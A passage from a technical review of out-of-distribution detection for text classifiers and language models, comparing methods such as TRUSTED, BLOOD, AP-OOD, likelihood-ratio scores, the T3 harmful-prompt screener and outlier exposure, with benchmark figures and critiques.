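It then looks up the class that the classifier predicts for the text, and measures how central z̄ is among the averaged embeddings of the training texts with the same predicted class. The measure is a data depth, a statistic that is high in the middle of a cloud of points and low at its edge. TRUSTED draws K random directions and computes

depth = (1/K) Σₖ min(aₖ, 1 − aₖ)

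where aₖ is the share of those training texts that lie on one side of the new text along direction k. Suppose there are 200 training texts. If 80 lie to the left of the new text and 120 to the right, that direction contributes 0.4. If the split is 2 to 198, it contributes 0.01. The depth cannot exceed 0.5, and its negative serves as the OOD score.

This depth needs no covariance matrix and does not assume Gaussian classes, but it gives no extra weight to directions in which the training texts hardly vary. Suppose the training embeddings have a variance of 4 horizontally and 0.01 vertically, and a new text lies 0.5 above their mean. Its squared Mahalanobis distance is 0.5²/0.01 = 25. Along a diagonal direction, however, it is only a quarter of a standard deviation from the mean, and if the embeddings are Gaussian, about 40% of the training texts would lie farther out in that direction.

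Colombo and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa on SST-2, IMDB, 20 Newsgroups and TREC-10. They tested the classifiers mostly on text from other tasks, with three random seeds and several checkpoints (copies of the network saved during training). The table gives the average AUROC and, in brackets, the false-alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of OOD texts.

| Embedding | Mahalanobis | Depth |
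| --- | --- | --- |
| Last layer | 93.8 (19.8) | 92.6 (37.8) |
| All layers, joined end to end | 90.4 (28.9) | 96.1 (19.1) |
| All layers, averaged | 81.2 (40.2) | 97.0 (15.4) |

MSP had an AUROC of 89.7%. Averaging the layers improved detection with the depth score but made it much worse with the Mahalanobis distance. Colombo and colleagues suggest that averaged embeddings are too far from Gaussian for the Mahalanobis distance, though they don't test this. The other layers evidently contain useful information, but a detector needs a suitable score to use it.

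Most of TRUSTED's advantage over the last-layer Mahalanobis distance came from the film-review classifiers. AUROC rose from 86.3% to 93.8% with SST-2 as ID data and from 93.3% to 98.6% with IMDB. It rose by less than a point on 20 Newsgroups and fell from 99.0% to 97.6% on TREC-10. A classifier that only has to separate positive from negative reviews can discard almost all other information by its last layer, so it may benefit most from the use of earlier layers.

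TRUSTED also became less accurate as fine-tuning continued, so averaging the layers does not fully protect a detector from the effects of training. After 10,000 training steps, the last-layer Mahalanobis distance worked better than TRUSTED for RoBERTa. Colombo and colleagues did not compare TRUSTED with an untuned network, so it is unclear how much of the lost information TRUSTED recovers.

### Scoring each layer separately

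*Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* (2023) computes a score in every layer and combines the scores instead of the embeddings. For an SST-2 classifier, the best layer for detecting OOD text depended on the text's source and was rarely the last one. Developers can't pick the best layer without OOD examples, so the method treats a text's scores in all the layers as a vector and checks whether that vector is unusual compared with the vectors of training texts.

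The researchers tested this on about 180 pairs of datasets in four languages, with classifiers of 2 to 150 classes. TRUSTED's combination of averaged layers and depth had an AUROC of only 74%, far below the 97% that Colombo and colleagues measured. The last-layer Mahalanobis distance reached 92%. Averaging the Mahalanobis distances from all layers gave 74%, while combining them with an isolation forest gave 94%. An isolation forest splits the data at random and counts the splits needed to separate a point from the rest. Unusual points need fewer splits.

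The best combination, which reached 99%, took each text's highest cosine similarity to any training text in every layer and applied the depth score to the resulting vectors. This result is hard to check from the paper alone because the printed formula compares each training text with the whole training set, including itself. Every training text would then have a similarity of 1 in every layer, and the depth score could not separate anything from these identical vectors. The experiments presumably left each text out of its own comparison.

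### How sharply one layer maps to the next

A bank that downloads a trained classifier may lack the training data needed to compute class means or find nearest neighbours. Jelenić and colleagues designed the BLOOD score for this situation. It requires only the network's weights, although the bank would still need some in-distribution messages to set a threshold.

BLOOD measures how much the output of a layer changes when its input changes slightly. Let h be a text's start-token vector in layer l, and let J be the Jacobian matrix of the map to the next layer. Each entry Jᵢⱼ is the rate at which coordinate i of the output changes with coordinate j of h. The score is the sum of the squared entries:

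φₗ = Σᵢ Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ²

A high value means the map is sharp around this text, so a small change in h would produce a very different output. Jelenić and colleagues expected training to make the map smooth around familiar texts but not around unfamiliar ones.

With 768 coordinates, computing the whole matrix takes 768 passes through each layer. BLOOD estimates the sum from M pairs of random vectors v and w, whose entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1:

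φₗ ≈ (1/M) Σₘ (wₘᵀ J vₘ)²

The estimate is correct on average because the products of different entries cancel. Suppose J has 3 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the exact sum of squares is 3² + 1² = 10. If the entries of v and w are random signs, wᵀJv is ±3 ± 1. Its square is 16 or 4 with equal probability, which averages to 10. Jelenić and colleagues drew the entries from a normal distribution and used 50 pairs.

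The tests of BLOOD used RoBERTa and ELECTRA, another pretrained transformer, fine-tuned on eight datasets, with sentences from the One Billion Word Benchmark, a large and varied corpus, as OOD data. One version of BLOOD averages the scores of all layers, and the other uses only the last step between layers. With ELECTRA, the last-step version had a higher AUROC than every other method without access to training data on seven of the eight datasets. With RoBERTa, the last-step version did so on only three datasets, and the averaged version did so on two others.

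Which of the two versions works better can depend on the dataset. With RoBERTa fine-tuned on SST-2, the averaged version had an AUROC of 50.6% and the last-step version 72.8%. On 20 Newsgroups, the averaged version was better, at 83.5% compared with 72.0%. Developers without OOD examples would not know which version to choose.

The Mahalanobis distance usually works better than BLOOD when the training data is available. It beat both versions of BLOOD in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. With RoBERTa, it reached 85.4% on SST-2 and 90.7% on 20 Newsgroups.

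### Simple and complex tasks

BLOOD's advantage over MSP tended to be larger for tasks that were harder to learn. To test whether difficulty was the cause, Jelenić and colleagues reduced three of the datasets to two classes each. The table gives the AUROC with all classes and then with two, using the last-step version of BLOOD.

| Model and ID data | BLOOD | MSP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RoBERTa, BigPatent | 89.5 → 79.7 | 70.2 → 89.7 |
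| RoBERTa, AmazonReviews | 93.2 → 88.2 | 89.1 → 93.3 |
| RoBERTa, MovieGenre | 85.2 → 84.8 | 75.0 → 78.1 |
| ELECTRA, BigPatent | 96.7 → 71.7 | 78.6 → 93.2 |
| ELECTRA, AmazonReviews | 91.7 → 90.7 | 87.7 → 96.2 |
| ELECTRA, MovieGenre | 90.6 → 91.4 | 73.8 → 88.0 |

MSP improved in every row, which fits the idea that ambiguity among known classes lowers confidence on familiar texts. BLOOD got worse in five of the six rows, though only on BigPatent was the drop very large with both models.

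Jelenić and colleagues suggest that an easy task changes the network mainly around familiar texts, where it smooths the map between layers. A hard task forces larger changes, which also make the map sharper around unfamiliar texts and so make those texts easier for BLOOD to detect. To check this, they measured how far fine-tuning had moved each text's vectors. In RoBERTa fine-tuned on TREC, the ID text's vectors had moved further than the OOD text's in 91% of random pairs. On the four harder datasets, this share was between 34% and 56%, and with two classes it rose to between 87% and 95%.

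The explanation fits RoBERTa better than ELECTRA. For ELECTRA, the share was already 93% on the full BigPatent dataset, where BLOOD did extremely well. With two classes, the share rose only to 97%, while BLOOD's AUROC fell by 25 points.

### Unusual tokens among ordinary ones

A detector that averages a text's token vectors can miss a few unusual tokens. Suppose each token vector has a single coordinate, usually 1 or −1, and each text has 20 tokens. An ordinary text might have 12 tokens at 1 and 8 at −1, giving an average of (12 − 8)/20 = 0.2. An unusual text might have 9 tokens at 1, 10 at −1 and one at 5, a value that no ordinary text contains. Its average is also (9 − 10 + 5)/20 = 0.2, so no score based on the average can separate the two texts.

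Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *AP-OOD*, replace the average with attention pooling, a weighted average in which the weights depend on the tokens. For token vectors z₁ to z_S and a learned vector w, called a query, the pooled vector is

z̄ = Σₛ pₛ zₛ, with pₛ = exp(β w · zₛ) / Σₜ exp(β w · zₜ)

The constant β controls how much more weight goes to tokens that match the query. With w = 1 and β = 1, the pooled value is 0.83 for the ordinary text and 4.32 for the unusual text, because its token with value 5 receives 84% of the weight.

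AP-OOD uses many queries w₁ to w_M. For each one, it compares the text's pooled vector z̄ⱼ with μⱼ, which it obtains by pooling the tokens of all the training texts together:

d² = Σⱼ (wⱼ · z̄ⱼ − wⱼ · μⱼ)²

If β is 0, all tokens get equal weight, and the formula can reproduce the Mahalanobis distance between averaged embeddings when there are as many queries as coordinates. Training adjusts only the queries and leaves the transformer unchanged. It minimises the average d² of ID texts minus Σⱼ log ‖wⱼ‖². The logarithmic term prevents the queries from shrinking to zero, which would make every distance zero, so the loss is lower for queries whose pooled values hardly vary between ID texts. The final OOD score is d² minus the same logarithmic term, which is constant after training and does not affect the ranking.

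Hofmann and colleagues tested AP-OOD on two text-generation tasks rather than on classification. One used a pretrained summarisation model, PEGASUS, fine-tuned on BBC news articles from the XSUM dataset. The OOD texts were articles from other publishers, Reddit posts and casual dialogues. The table gives the FAR95 of detectors that use embeddings of the input. Deep SVDD, the best of the earlier methods here, trains a small network to map in-distribution examples close to a central point.

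| OOD data | Mahalanobis | Deep SVDD | AP-OOD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CNN and Daily Mail | 92.2 | 74.2 | 12.9 |
| Newsroom (38 publications) | 64.0 | 36.1 | 5.8 |
| Reddit | 2.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Dialogues | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Average | 39.69 | 27.84 | 4.67 |

Reddit posts and dialogues were easy to detect even with averaged embeddings, so nearly all of the improvement came from news articles by other publishers. This may be because publishers repeat standard phrases, which affect only a few tokens in each article.

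The other task was English–French translation, with eight OOD sources that included subtitles, legal texts and the Koran. The best earlier method, the perplexity of the generated translation, had an average FAR95 of 77.08%. AP-OOD, applied to embeddings of the output, lowered this only to 70.37%. On one set of news sentences, AP-OOD's FAR95 was 94%, about what random scores would give. But that set came from WMT15, which also supplied the training data, so some of its sentences may resemble the training data.

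Hofmann and colleagues explain that perplexity is more competitive in translation because the source sentence leaves little freedom in the output, so uncertainty about the next word is more likely to reflect an unfamiliar input. That does not explain why AP-OOD did so much worse on translation than on summaries. Pretraining may be part of the reason, because the summarization model, PEGASUS, was pretrained, while the translation model learned only from translation data.

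### Semantic and background shifts

Of the methods here that use other layers or single tokens, only BLOOD has separate published results for semantic and background shifts. For the semantic shift, Jelenić and colleagues used half of the 20 newsgroups as ID data and the other half as OOD. For the background shift, they used SST-2 film reviews as ID data and Yelp reviews as OOD. The table gives the AUROC.

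| Model and score | Unseen newsgroups | Yelp reviews |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RoBERTa, BLOOD | 61.6 | 62.7 |
| RoBERTa, MSP | 69.5 | 54.3 |
| RoBERTa, Mahalanobis | 72.0 | 59.4 |
| ELECTRA, BLOOD | 62.5 | 59.4 |
| ELECTRA, MSP | 63.2 | 43.0 |
| ELECTRA, Mahalanobis | 64.2 | 39.3 |

BLOOD did best of the methods tested on Yelp reviews, but its AUROC of about 60% is too low to be of much use. Arora, Huang and He reached an AUROC of 98.7% on the same two sources, SST-2 and Yelp, using the perplexity of a GPT-2 fine-tuned on SST-2. BLOOD therefore picks up only a small part of the difference between the two sources.

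Colombo and colleagues used SST-2 and IMDB as OOD data for each other and regard this pair as a background shift, but they mostly report averages that combine it with cross-task shifts. They planned to use the kFolden benchmark, which separates the two kinds of shift, but dropped it because they could not reproduce its baseline results, even after contacting the kFolden researchers. In *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection*, the OOD texts always come from a different dataset, so no test isolates a class missing from the training dataset.

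AP-OOD's closest test of background shift uses the articles from other publishers. Semantic shift has no direct equivalent in summarisation or translation, because these tasks have no classes. The only classifier in the paper's main experiments learned to recognise machines from sound recordings. On recordings of unfamiliar machines, AP-OOD had a FAR95 of 22%, compared with 36% for MSP.

Attention pooling might help a bank distinguish "freeze my card" from "unfreeze my card", since only one word differs. But none of these experiments tests it on a text classifier, and fine-tuning may affect the two words differently when only one of the requests is a known intent. Applying TRUSTED and AP-OOD to the eight pairs of Chen and colleagues, where fine-tuning had opposite effects on the two kinds of shift, would be a useful test.

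## Generative language models as detectors

BERT and RoBERTa learned to fill in hidden words, so the vector of each token depends on the text on both sides of it. Generative language models such as Meta's LLaMA (2023) learn to predict the next token, so each vector depends only on the tokens up to that point. They are also far larger, with 7 billion parameters in the smallest LLaMA compared with about 0.36 billion in RoBERTa-large. A bank that already uses a generative model to answer its customers might want to use it for detection too, but findings about RoBERTa may not hold for that model.

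In *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023) tested LLaMA models with 7, 13, 30 and 65 billion parameters. They used the last token's vector as the text's embedding because a start token's vector in these models cannot depend on the tokens after it.

### Classifying by writing the label

Developers can use discriminative fine-tuning, which attaches a classification head to LLaMA as they would to RoBERTa. In generative fine-tuning, they put each text into a short template and train the model to write the class name, such as "positive", after it. Only the tokens of the class name count towards the loss.

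Liu and colleagues did this with LoRA, a method that leaves each original weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two narrow matrices:

W′ = W + BA

In the 7-billion-parameter model, W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million entries. B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so training adjusts only 131,072 numbers for that matrix.

A model that writes its answer produces a logit for each token in its vocabulary rather than for each class. For MSP and the energy score, Liu and colleagues therefore used only the logit of each class name's first token. They renamed a class if its name began with the same token as another. They also tested Mahalanobis and cosine distance. The cosine score is one minus the highest cosine similarity to any stored ID text. For vectors of length 1, the squared Euclidean distance is 2(1 − cosine similarity), so this score ranks texts as kNN does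 with k = 1.

### Size and fine-tuning

Two of the tests are cross-task shifts, with SST-2 or 20 Newsgroups as ID data. The other two are semantic shifts, in which half of CLINC150's banking or travel intents are ID and the other half are OOD. The table gives the AUROC of the cosine score, with FAR95 in brackets.

| ID data | 7B, untuned | 65B, untuned | 7B, fine-tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
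| SST-2 | 99.0 (0.6) | 99.0 (0.7) | 99.3 (0.5) |
| 20 Newsgroups | 99.8 (0.0) | 99.9 (0.0) | 99.3 (0.7) |
| Half of the banking intents | 89.1 (58.7) | 95.6 (20.0) | 96.4 (14.7) |
| Half of the travel intents | 88.7 (73.8) | 97.6 (7.6) | 97.8 (4.9) |

Even the smallest LLaMA detected text from other tasks almost perfectly without fine-tuning. Unseen intents were harder to detect, and fine-tuning the smallest model helped slightly more with them than switching to a model nine times as large. On the banking intents, the three smaller models all scored between 89% and 91%, and only the largest did clearly better. Liu and colleagues report no fine-tuned results for the larger models, so it is unclear whether combining fine-tuning with a larger model would help more than either alone.

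Fine-tuning therefore helps LLaMA detect semantic shifts, as it does RoBERTa. It is still unclear whether it also makes background shifts harder to detect, because Liu and colleagues left IMDB out of the OOD data when SST-2 was the ID data. They excluded it because both are sentiment tasks, but this is the pair on which fine-tuning hurt RoBERTa most.

They do have some evidence that the form of fine-tuning matters. They fine-tuned LLaMA on SST-2, once with a classification head and once to generate the label as text, and plotted detection performance during training. The distance scores deteriorated with the classification head, as they had with RoBERTa, but stayed good when the model generated the label. One possible reason is that generative fine-tuning keeps the pretrained output layer and so avoids the early errors of a new, random head. However, the comparison covers only one dataset,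 and the results are plotted without reported figures. In a separate plot with 20 Newsgroups as ID data, generative fine-tuning split the posts into clusters by class, and these clusters remained separate from the OOD texts.

The cosine score had its clearest advantage when examples were scarce. With one example of each banking intent, it reached an AUROC of 90.5%, while the Mahalanobis distance scored exactly 50% because a single example per class leaves no variation from which to estimate a covariance. With five examples per intent, the cosine score reached 96.2% and the Mahalanobis distance 86.3%.

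Liu and colleagues attribute the success of the cosine score to isotropy, meaning that the embeddings point in all directions instead of clustering in a narrow cone. The average cosine similarity they measured between pairs of CLINC150 queries was 0.999 for RoBERTa-large (an angle of about 2°) and 0.47 for LLaMA-7B (about 62°). LLaMA's embeddings are more spread out but not isotropic, since the average would then be close to zero. A narrow cone also doesn't prevent detection. With 20 Newsgroups as ID data, the cosine score of the untuned RoBERTa-large had an AUROC of 99.8%, the same as LLaMA-7B's.

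After fine-tuning on the banking intents, RoBERTa-large reached 79.3% with the cosine score and 82.1% with the Mahalanobis distance, while LLaMA-7B reached about 96% with either. RoBERTa tended to accept questions about bills as questions about a bank balance. LLaMA usually rejected these, but it also accepted "what is the balance on my bills". The RoBERTa figures are surprisingly low compared with the 98.4% that Podolskiy and colleagues measured on CLINC150, even for a harder test, so some of the gap between RoBERTa and LLaMA may come from how well each model was trained.

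These LLaMA models are now several generations old, so their exact scores are mainly of historical interest. Barkley and colleagues tested newer Qwen3 models in 2026, and their results support part of the LLaMA findings, since the larger of two models detected CLINC150's unsupported queries better without fine-tuning.

### Dividing out what any language model would predict

A generative model also assigns a probability to the text itself. Fine-tuning it on the bank's messages should raise the probability it assigns to them. But, as with GPT-2, a short or predictable text can get a higher probability than a real banking message.

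Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, compare the fine-tuned model with the base model from which it was made:

Ratio score = log p_base(x) − log p_fine-tuned(x)

The pretrained and fine-tuned models both assign high probability to short texts and common phrases, so this effect largely cancels in the ratio of their likelihoods. The ratio therefore mainly measures how much fine-tuning changed the probability of the text.

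The next table gives invented log-likelihoods for two texts, a long message about a lost card and a proverb that a customer typed into the chat.

| Text | Tokens | Base model | Fine-tuned model | Fine-tuned, per token | Ratio score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lost-card message | 40 | −120 | −80 | −2.0 | −40 |
| Proverb | 8 | −8 | −12 | −1.5 | 4 |

The fine-tuned model gives the proverb a much higher likelihood than the lost-card message (−12 against −80). Dividing by the number of tokens doesn't correct this, because the proverb is also easier to predict token by token. The ratio corrects it because fine-tuning made the lost-card message far more likely and the proverb slightly less likely, so the proverb gets the higher OOD score.

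The method applies the Neyman–Pearson lemma, using the base model in place of the unknown OOD density. Zhang and colleagues thereby assume that OOD texts are still ordinary human language. Using the likelihood alone amounts to assuming that every string of characters is equally likely to be an OOD input.

The tests used Llama 2 and Mistral, another family of open models, both fine-tuned with LoRA on ID texts without class labels. With 20 Newsgroups as ID data and SST-2 as OOD data, plain likelihood from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 had an AUROC of 0.8%, because newsgroup posts are much longer and therefore get lower likelihoods. The likelihood ratio had an AUROC of 100% on SST-2 and on six other OOD sources.

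Length may have helped the detector this time. The ratio is a sum over tokens, so a long familiar text can get a strongly negative score, while a familiar message of three tokens stays close to zero, near the proverb's score. Newsgroup posts are long, and most of the OOD texts were short. But length can't explain the whole result, because the ratio also separated the posts from IMDB reviews, which are nearly as long.

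The next table gives the AUROC of three methods on three sets of unseen intents. The last column gives results for the method of Podolskiy and colleagues, a fine-tuned transformer with the Mahalanobis distance, which Zhang and colleagues reran on the same splits. It is the only one of the three methods that uses class labels.

| Dataset | Plain likelihood, Llama 7B | Ratio, Llama 7B | Mahalanobis with labels |
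| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ROSTD | 96.0 | 99.4 | 99.8 |
| SNIPS | 91.2 | 99.3 | 97.8 |
| CLINC150 | 82.1 | 91.7 | 98.2 |

On CLINC150, a much smaller network trained with labels clearly beat the ratio. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the 150 intents give the labelled method more to learn from. The 13-billion-parameter Llama did no better than the smaller one here (91.5%).

The assumption about ordinary language fails for some kinds of spam. After fine-tuning on legitimate text messages only, the ratio detected spam messages with an AUROC of 86.6%, compared with 96.0% for plain likelihood. Spammers often misspell words on purpose to avoid filters. Both models find such spellings unlikely, so dividing one likelihood by the other removes the very thing that gives the spam away. On the Enron collection of emails the order was reversed, with 99.1% for the ratio and 72.1% for plain likelihood.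 (The paper's notation leaves it unclear whether "plain likelihood" comes from the fine-tuned model or the base one.)

Short questions caused more serious problems. Zhang and colleagues tried to detect general questions from the BoolQ dataset using Llama 2 models that other groups had specialised in mathematics or law. They computed the ratio for the question, the specialised model's answer, both together, and the answer given the question. The table shows the AUROC.

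| Specialised model | Question | Answer | Both | Answer given question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 13.0 | 61.4 | 63.6 | 75.1 |
| Law | 38.7 | 88.8 | 26.9 | 13.1 |

The version that worked best for mathematics worked worst for law, and a developer without OOD examples could not know which to use. Using the question alone may have worked so badly partly because of how the models were specialised. If the training loss counted only the answers, training did not directly increase the probability that the models assigned to mathematical or legal questions.

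The same problem would arise for a bank that trained LLaMA to write the names of intents. That training teaches the model to predict labels rather than customers' messages, so the ratio might contain little information about the messages. The bank would have to fine-tune on the messages instead. With LoRA, it would need to store only one copy of the model and could run each message through it twice, with and without the added matrices.

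### Screening harmful prompts

Companies that run chat assistants usually screen prompts with classifiers trained on examples of harmful requests, but new kinds of attack may not resemble any of those examples. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) proposes learning only what safe prompts look like and flagging everything else. Its detector, T3, learned from about 40,000 safe prompts from three public instruction collections.

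T3 doesn't fine-tune a language model. It runs each prompt through three existing embedding models, one of them built on Qwen3. In each embedding space it draws a ball around every safe reference prompt, just large enough to contain its k nearest safe neighbours. It draws a similar ball around each prompt under test, using the other prompts in the test set as neighbours. It then computes four features:

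- whether the tested prompt falls inside any safe prompt's ball
- how many of those balls contain it
- what share of the safe prompts fall inside its own ball
- whether its own ball contains any safe prompt at all

T3 uses three embedding models to compute twelve numbers for each prompt. It fits either a mixture of Gaussians or a one-class support vector machine to the numbers from safe prompts, then flags prompts whose numbers are unusual.

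The next table gives results for the support vector machine version. The last column is the share of safe prompts that T3 flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of harmful texts. Hendrycks and colleagues used the same reversed form of FAR95.

| Harmful texts | AUROC | Safe prompts flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OffensEval (offensive tweets) | 99.4 | 2.0 |
| Civil Comments (toxic online comments) | 96.8 | 17.2 |
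| AdvBench (harmful requests) | 95.8 | 17.3 |
| JailbreakBench (attacks on safety training) | 86.2 | 45.4 |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 81.0 | 58.5 |
| MaliciousInstruct (harmful requests) | 75.9 | 68.0 |
| BeaverTails (harmful requests) | 60.8 | 87.6 |
| XSTest (requests that test safety limits) | 58.0 | 87.6 |

The Gaussian version did better on the last three, but still flagged between 59% and 81% of safe prompts.

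T3 was best at detecting texts that differ from its training prompts in form as well as content. Offensive tweets, for example, differ from the safe prompts in format as well as offensiveness, because the safe prompts are instructions to an assistant. The safe examples in these tests always came from the same kind of instruction collections, so a detector that flagged every tweet, however polite, would have scored just as well. Similarly, T3 was trained on English and detects harmful text about equally well in 14 other languages and scripts, but a detector that flagged anything not in English would be equally consistent. Ganguly and colleagues would need to test harmless tweets and harmless prompts in other languages to settle this.

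On OR-Bench, which contains harmless requests that look risky, T3 flagged 22% to 25% of requests, fewer than most of the specialised safety classifiers but more than Llama Guard 3, which flagged 15%. T3 also reached an AUROC of 98% on harmful requests that an attack method had disguised as a student's questions. This suggests that it can detect more than an unusual format, although prompts rewritten by one method may share a pattern of their own.

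T3 uses other test prompts as neighbours, which may also have made some tests easier. If a batch contains hundreds of similar harmful prompts, each has very close neighbours, so its ball is tiny and unlikely to contain a safe prompt. In a batch of ordinary prompts, the same harmful prompt would have a larger ball and could look more normal.

Ganguly and colleagues compare T3's 2.0% on OffensEval with 75.2% for what they call the best baseline, but their results also include 51.7% for Perspective API, a commercial tool for detecting toxic comments. On Civil Comments, Perspective flagged 14.1% of safe prompts, fewer than T3. Ganguly and colleagues also conclude that older OOD methods fail catastrophically at this task, yet in one of their illustrations, a plain Mahalanobis distance separated safe from toxic texts with an AUROC of 94.4%.

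T3's hardest test used pairs of responses from an Anthropic dataset in which human raters had preferred one response to the other. The preferred responses served as ID data, and neither T3 nor any other method did much better than chance. Many preferred responses contained profanity themselves, and some pairs differed by a single word. Ganguly and colleagues conclude that the approach depends on a well-chosen collection of safe examples.

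### Human writing as the outlier

Detectors of machine-written text are usually classifiers trained on both human and machine examples. In *Human Texts Are Outliers*, Zeng, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that no training set can represent the variety of human writing. They treat machine-written text as ID and human text as OOD.

Their theorem shows that a classifier can have an almost optimal loss on its training data and a much higher loss in use if the human texts in training are unrepresentative. With equal amounts of human and machine text, and a divergence of 19 between the human texts in training and those in use, the excess loss in use can be more than 0.9 × 0.5 × (19 + 1) = 9 times the excess in training. The theorem proves only that such a classifier exists, and ordinary training might not find it.

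Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned a text encoder such as RoBERTa with three OOD methods. The simplest, Deep SVDD, pulls the embeddings of machine texts towards a central point and uses the distance from that point as the OOD score. The second, HRN, trains a one-class classifier for each family of language models, and the third uses the energy score.

All three methods were trained on both human and machine text. Zeng and colleagues added a contrastive loss that separates labelled human texts from machine texts, and gave it the same weight as the OOD loss. The energy method also uses human texts to push their energies up. The experiment therefore shows what a one-class loss adds to training on both kinds of text, but not how well the methods would work if trained on machine text alone.

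The main dataset, DeepFake, contains human texts and the output of 27 language models. M4 covers several languages, and RAID includes machine texts paraphrased or misspelled to avoid detection. The table gives AUROC, with FPR95 in brackets. DeTeCtive, an earlier detector, also uses contrastive training on human and machine text, but no one-class loss.

| Test | DeTeCtive | Deep SVDD | HRN | Energy |
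| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepFake | 95.6 (16.1) | 98.3 (8.9) | 97.0 (4.4) | 97.6 (12.3) |
| M4, several languages | 93.1 (52.4) | 96.4 (18.2) | 96.4 (24.9) | 96.2 (10.7) |
| RAID, altered texts | 85.1 (74.3) | 94.7 (38.3) | 88.1 (57.5) | 93.6 (28.3) |
| DeepFake, unseen domains | 76.5 (89.2) | 97.9 (10.2) | 98.0 (12.0) | 96.0 (8.3) |
| DeepFake, unseen models | 84.3 (70.8) | 93.4 (25.8) | 95.2 (30.9) | 90.2 (38.1) |

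Under the usual definition, with machine text as ID, the figure in brackets is the share of human texts that the detector labels machine-written when it recognises 95% of machine texts. This error matters most to a student accused of using a chatbot. But Zeng and colleagues at one point describe a high value as machine texts passing for human, so it isn't certain which error they measured. They also report HRN's figure on RAID as 70.0% in their ablation, not 57.5%.

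The gain over DeTeCtive was small on familiar domains and very large on unseen ones, which fits the argument that human writing varies too much to sample. Results were weaker on altered texts and unseen models, where the change is in the machine text. Companies release new language models every few weeks, and a detector that treats anything unfamiliar as human will tend to classify the output of these models as human writing.

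## What examples of unfamiliar text add

In Balachandran's test on newsgroup posts, a linear classifier trained on some of the held-out Macintosh posts scored at least 28 points higher than any detector fitted only to the known groups. This gap is one measure of what a detector loses by training without unfamiliar text, but the classifier was trained on the same kind of post it was tested on. A bank cannot collect examples of everything customers might ask. It could instead train on outliers collected elsewhere or made by altering its own messages.

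### Outlier exposure

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, added a second term to the usual classification loss. For a familiar text x with label y and an outlier x′, the loss is

loss = −log p_y(x) + λ × [ −(1/m) Σⱼ log pⱼ(x′) ]

The term in brackets is lowest when the classifier gives all m classes the same probability on the outlier. With two classes, an outlier that the classifier assigns to one class with 99% confidence contributes −½(log 0.99 + log 0.01) ≈ 2.31, while an even split contributes log 2 ≈ 0.69. After training, the detector uses MSP as before.

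For text, Hendrycks and colleagues set λ to 1 and used GRUs, small recurrent networks without BERT's pretraining. They trained each network for five epochs on familiar text, then for two more with outliers, which were single sentences from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. None of the ten OOD test sources came from Wikipedia. The table gives the percentage of familiar texts that MSP flags at the threshold that catches 90% of OOD texts, before and after outlier exposure. The columns are the ID datasets, and "web reviews" are product reviews from the English Web Treebank.

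| OOD source | 20 Newsgroups | TREC questions | SST film reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SNLI | 38.2 → 12.5 | 18.2 → 4.2 | 57.3 → 33.4 |
| IMDB | 45.0 → 18.6 | 49.6 → 0.6 | 83.1 → 32.6 |
| Yelp | 45.9 → 3.9 | 50.9 → 0.4 | 82.0 → 11.3 |
| WMT16 | 45.8 → 2.0 | 50.7 → 0.2 | 76.0 → 17.1 |
| Web reviews | 40.7 → 1.7 | 46.1 → 0.4 | 79.6 → 41.4 |
| Average of all ten | 42.4 → 4.9 | 43.5 → 0.8 | 74.9 → 27.3 |

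Training with outliers from Wikipedia clearly improved detection even of text unlike Wikipedia, such as restaurant reviews and image descriptions. The choice of outliers made little difference in one comparison, where the SST classifier's average AUROC was 89.3% with WikiText-2 and 90.1% with books from Project Gutenberg.

Without outliers, the SST classifier, a GRU, had an AUROC of only 61.6%, so it had a lot of room to improve. A fine-tuned BERT-base, also trained without outliers, averaged 88.1% in the 2020 comparison of eleven film-review classifiers, though the OOD sources only partly overlapped. Pretraining therefore seems to provide much of the benefit the GRU got from outliers, at least for cross-task shifts.

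Outlier exposure also made the SST classifier less confident about IMDB reviews, which it could still have labelled as positive or negative. The AUROC on IMDB rose from 54% to 86%. This would count as an increase in false alarms under Zhou and colleagues' definition.

### Outliers that are too easy or too few in kind

A classifier can reduce the outlier term without learning anything useful about unfamiliar text. If every outlier contains punctuation found only in Wikipedia articles, for example, the classifier can learn to give low-confidence predictions whenever that punctuation appears. Hendrycks and colleagues report that detection of out-of-distribution text improved significantly when they preprocessed the outliers to be closer to the familiar texts, which removes such cues. When they used noisy images as outliers, the classifier memorised the noise pattern and detected new kinds of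 outlier no better than before.

The variety of the outliers mattered more than their quantity. In one experiment, a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, was exposed to outliers from CIFAR-100, which has 100 other classes. The area under the precision–recall curve, a measure that takes account of how rare outliers are, was 78.5% with ten outlier classes and 85.1% with 30. Going from 30 to 50 classes added only 0.2 points.

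None of their text tests used a class missing from the familiar dataset, but some of their image tests did, with mixed results. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and CIFAR-100 as OOD data, exposure to a large, varied collection of web photographs raised the AUROC from 87.9% to 93.3%. With the roles reversed, the AUROC rose only from 75.4% to 75.7%. It also rose little, from 61.5% to 63.1%, for a scene classifier tested on scene categories it had not been trained on. Exposure to a broad collection of outliers may not teach a network the fine distinctions needed to detect a particular unseen class.

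### Out-of-scope queries as another intent

CLINC150 includes out-of-scope queries for training, which are much closer to what a dialogue system will receive than Wikipedia sentences are. Larson and colleagues treated them as a 151st intent and fine-tuned BERT on all 151. With 100 of these queries, BERT detected 40.3% of the out-of-scope queries in the test set, fewer than the 52.3% it detected with a threshold on its top probability. With 250, it detected 59.2%, and its accuracy on supported intents hardly changed.

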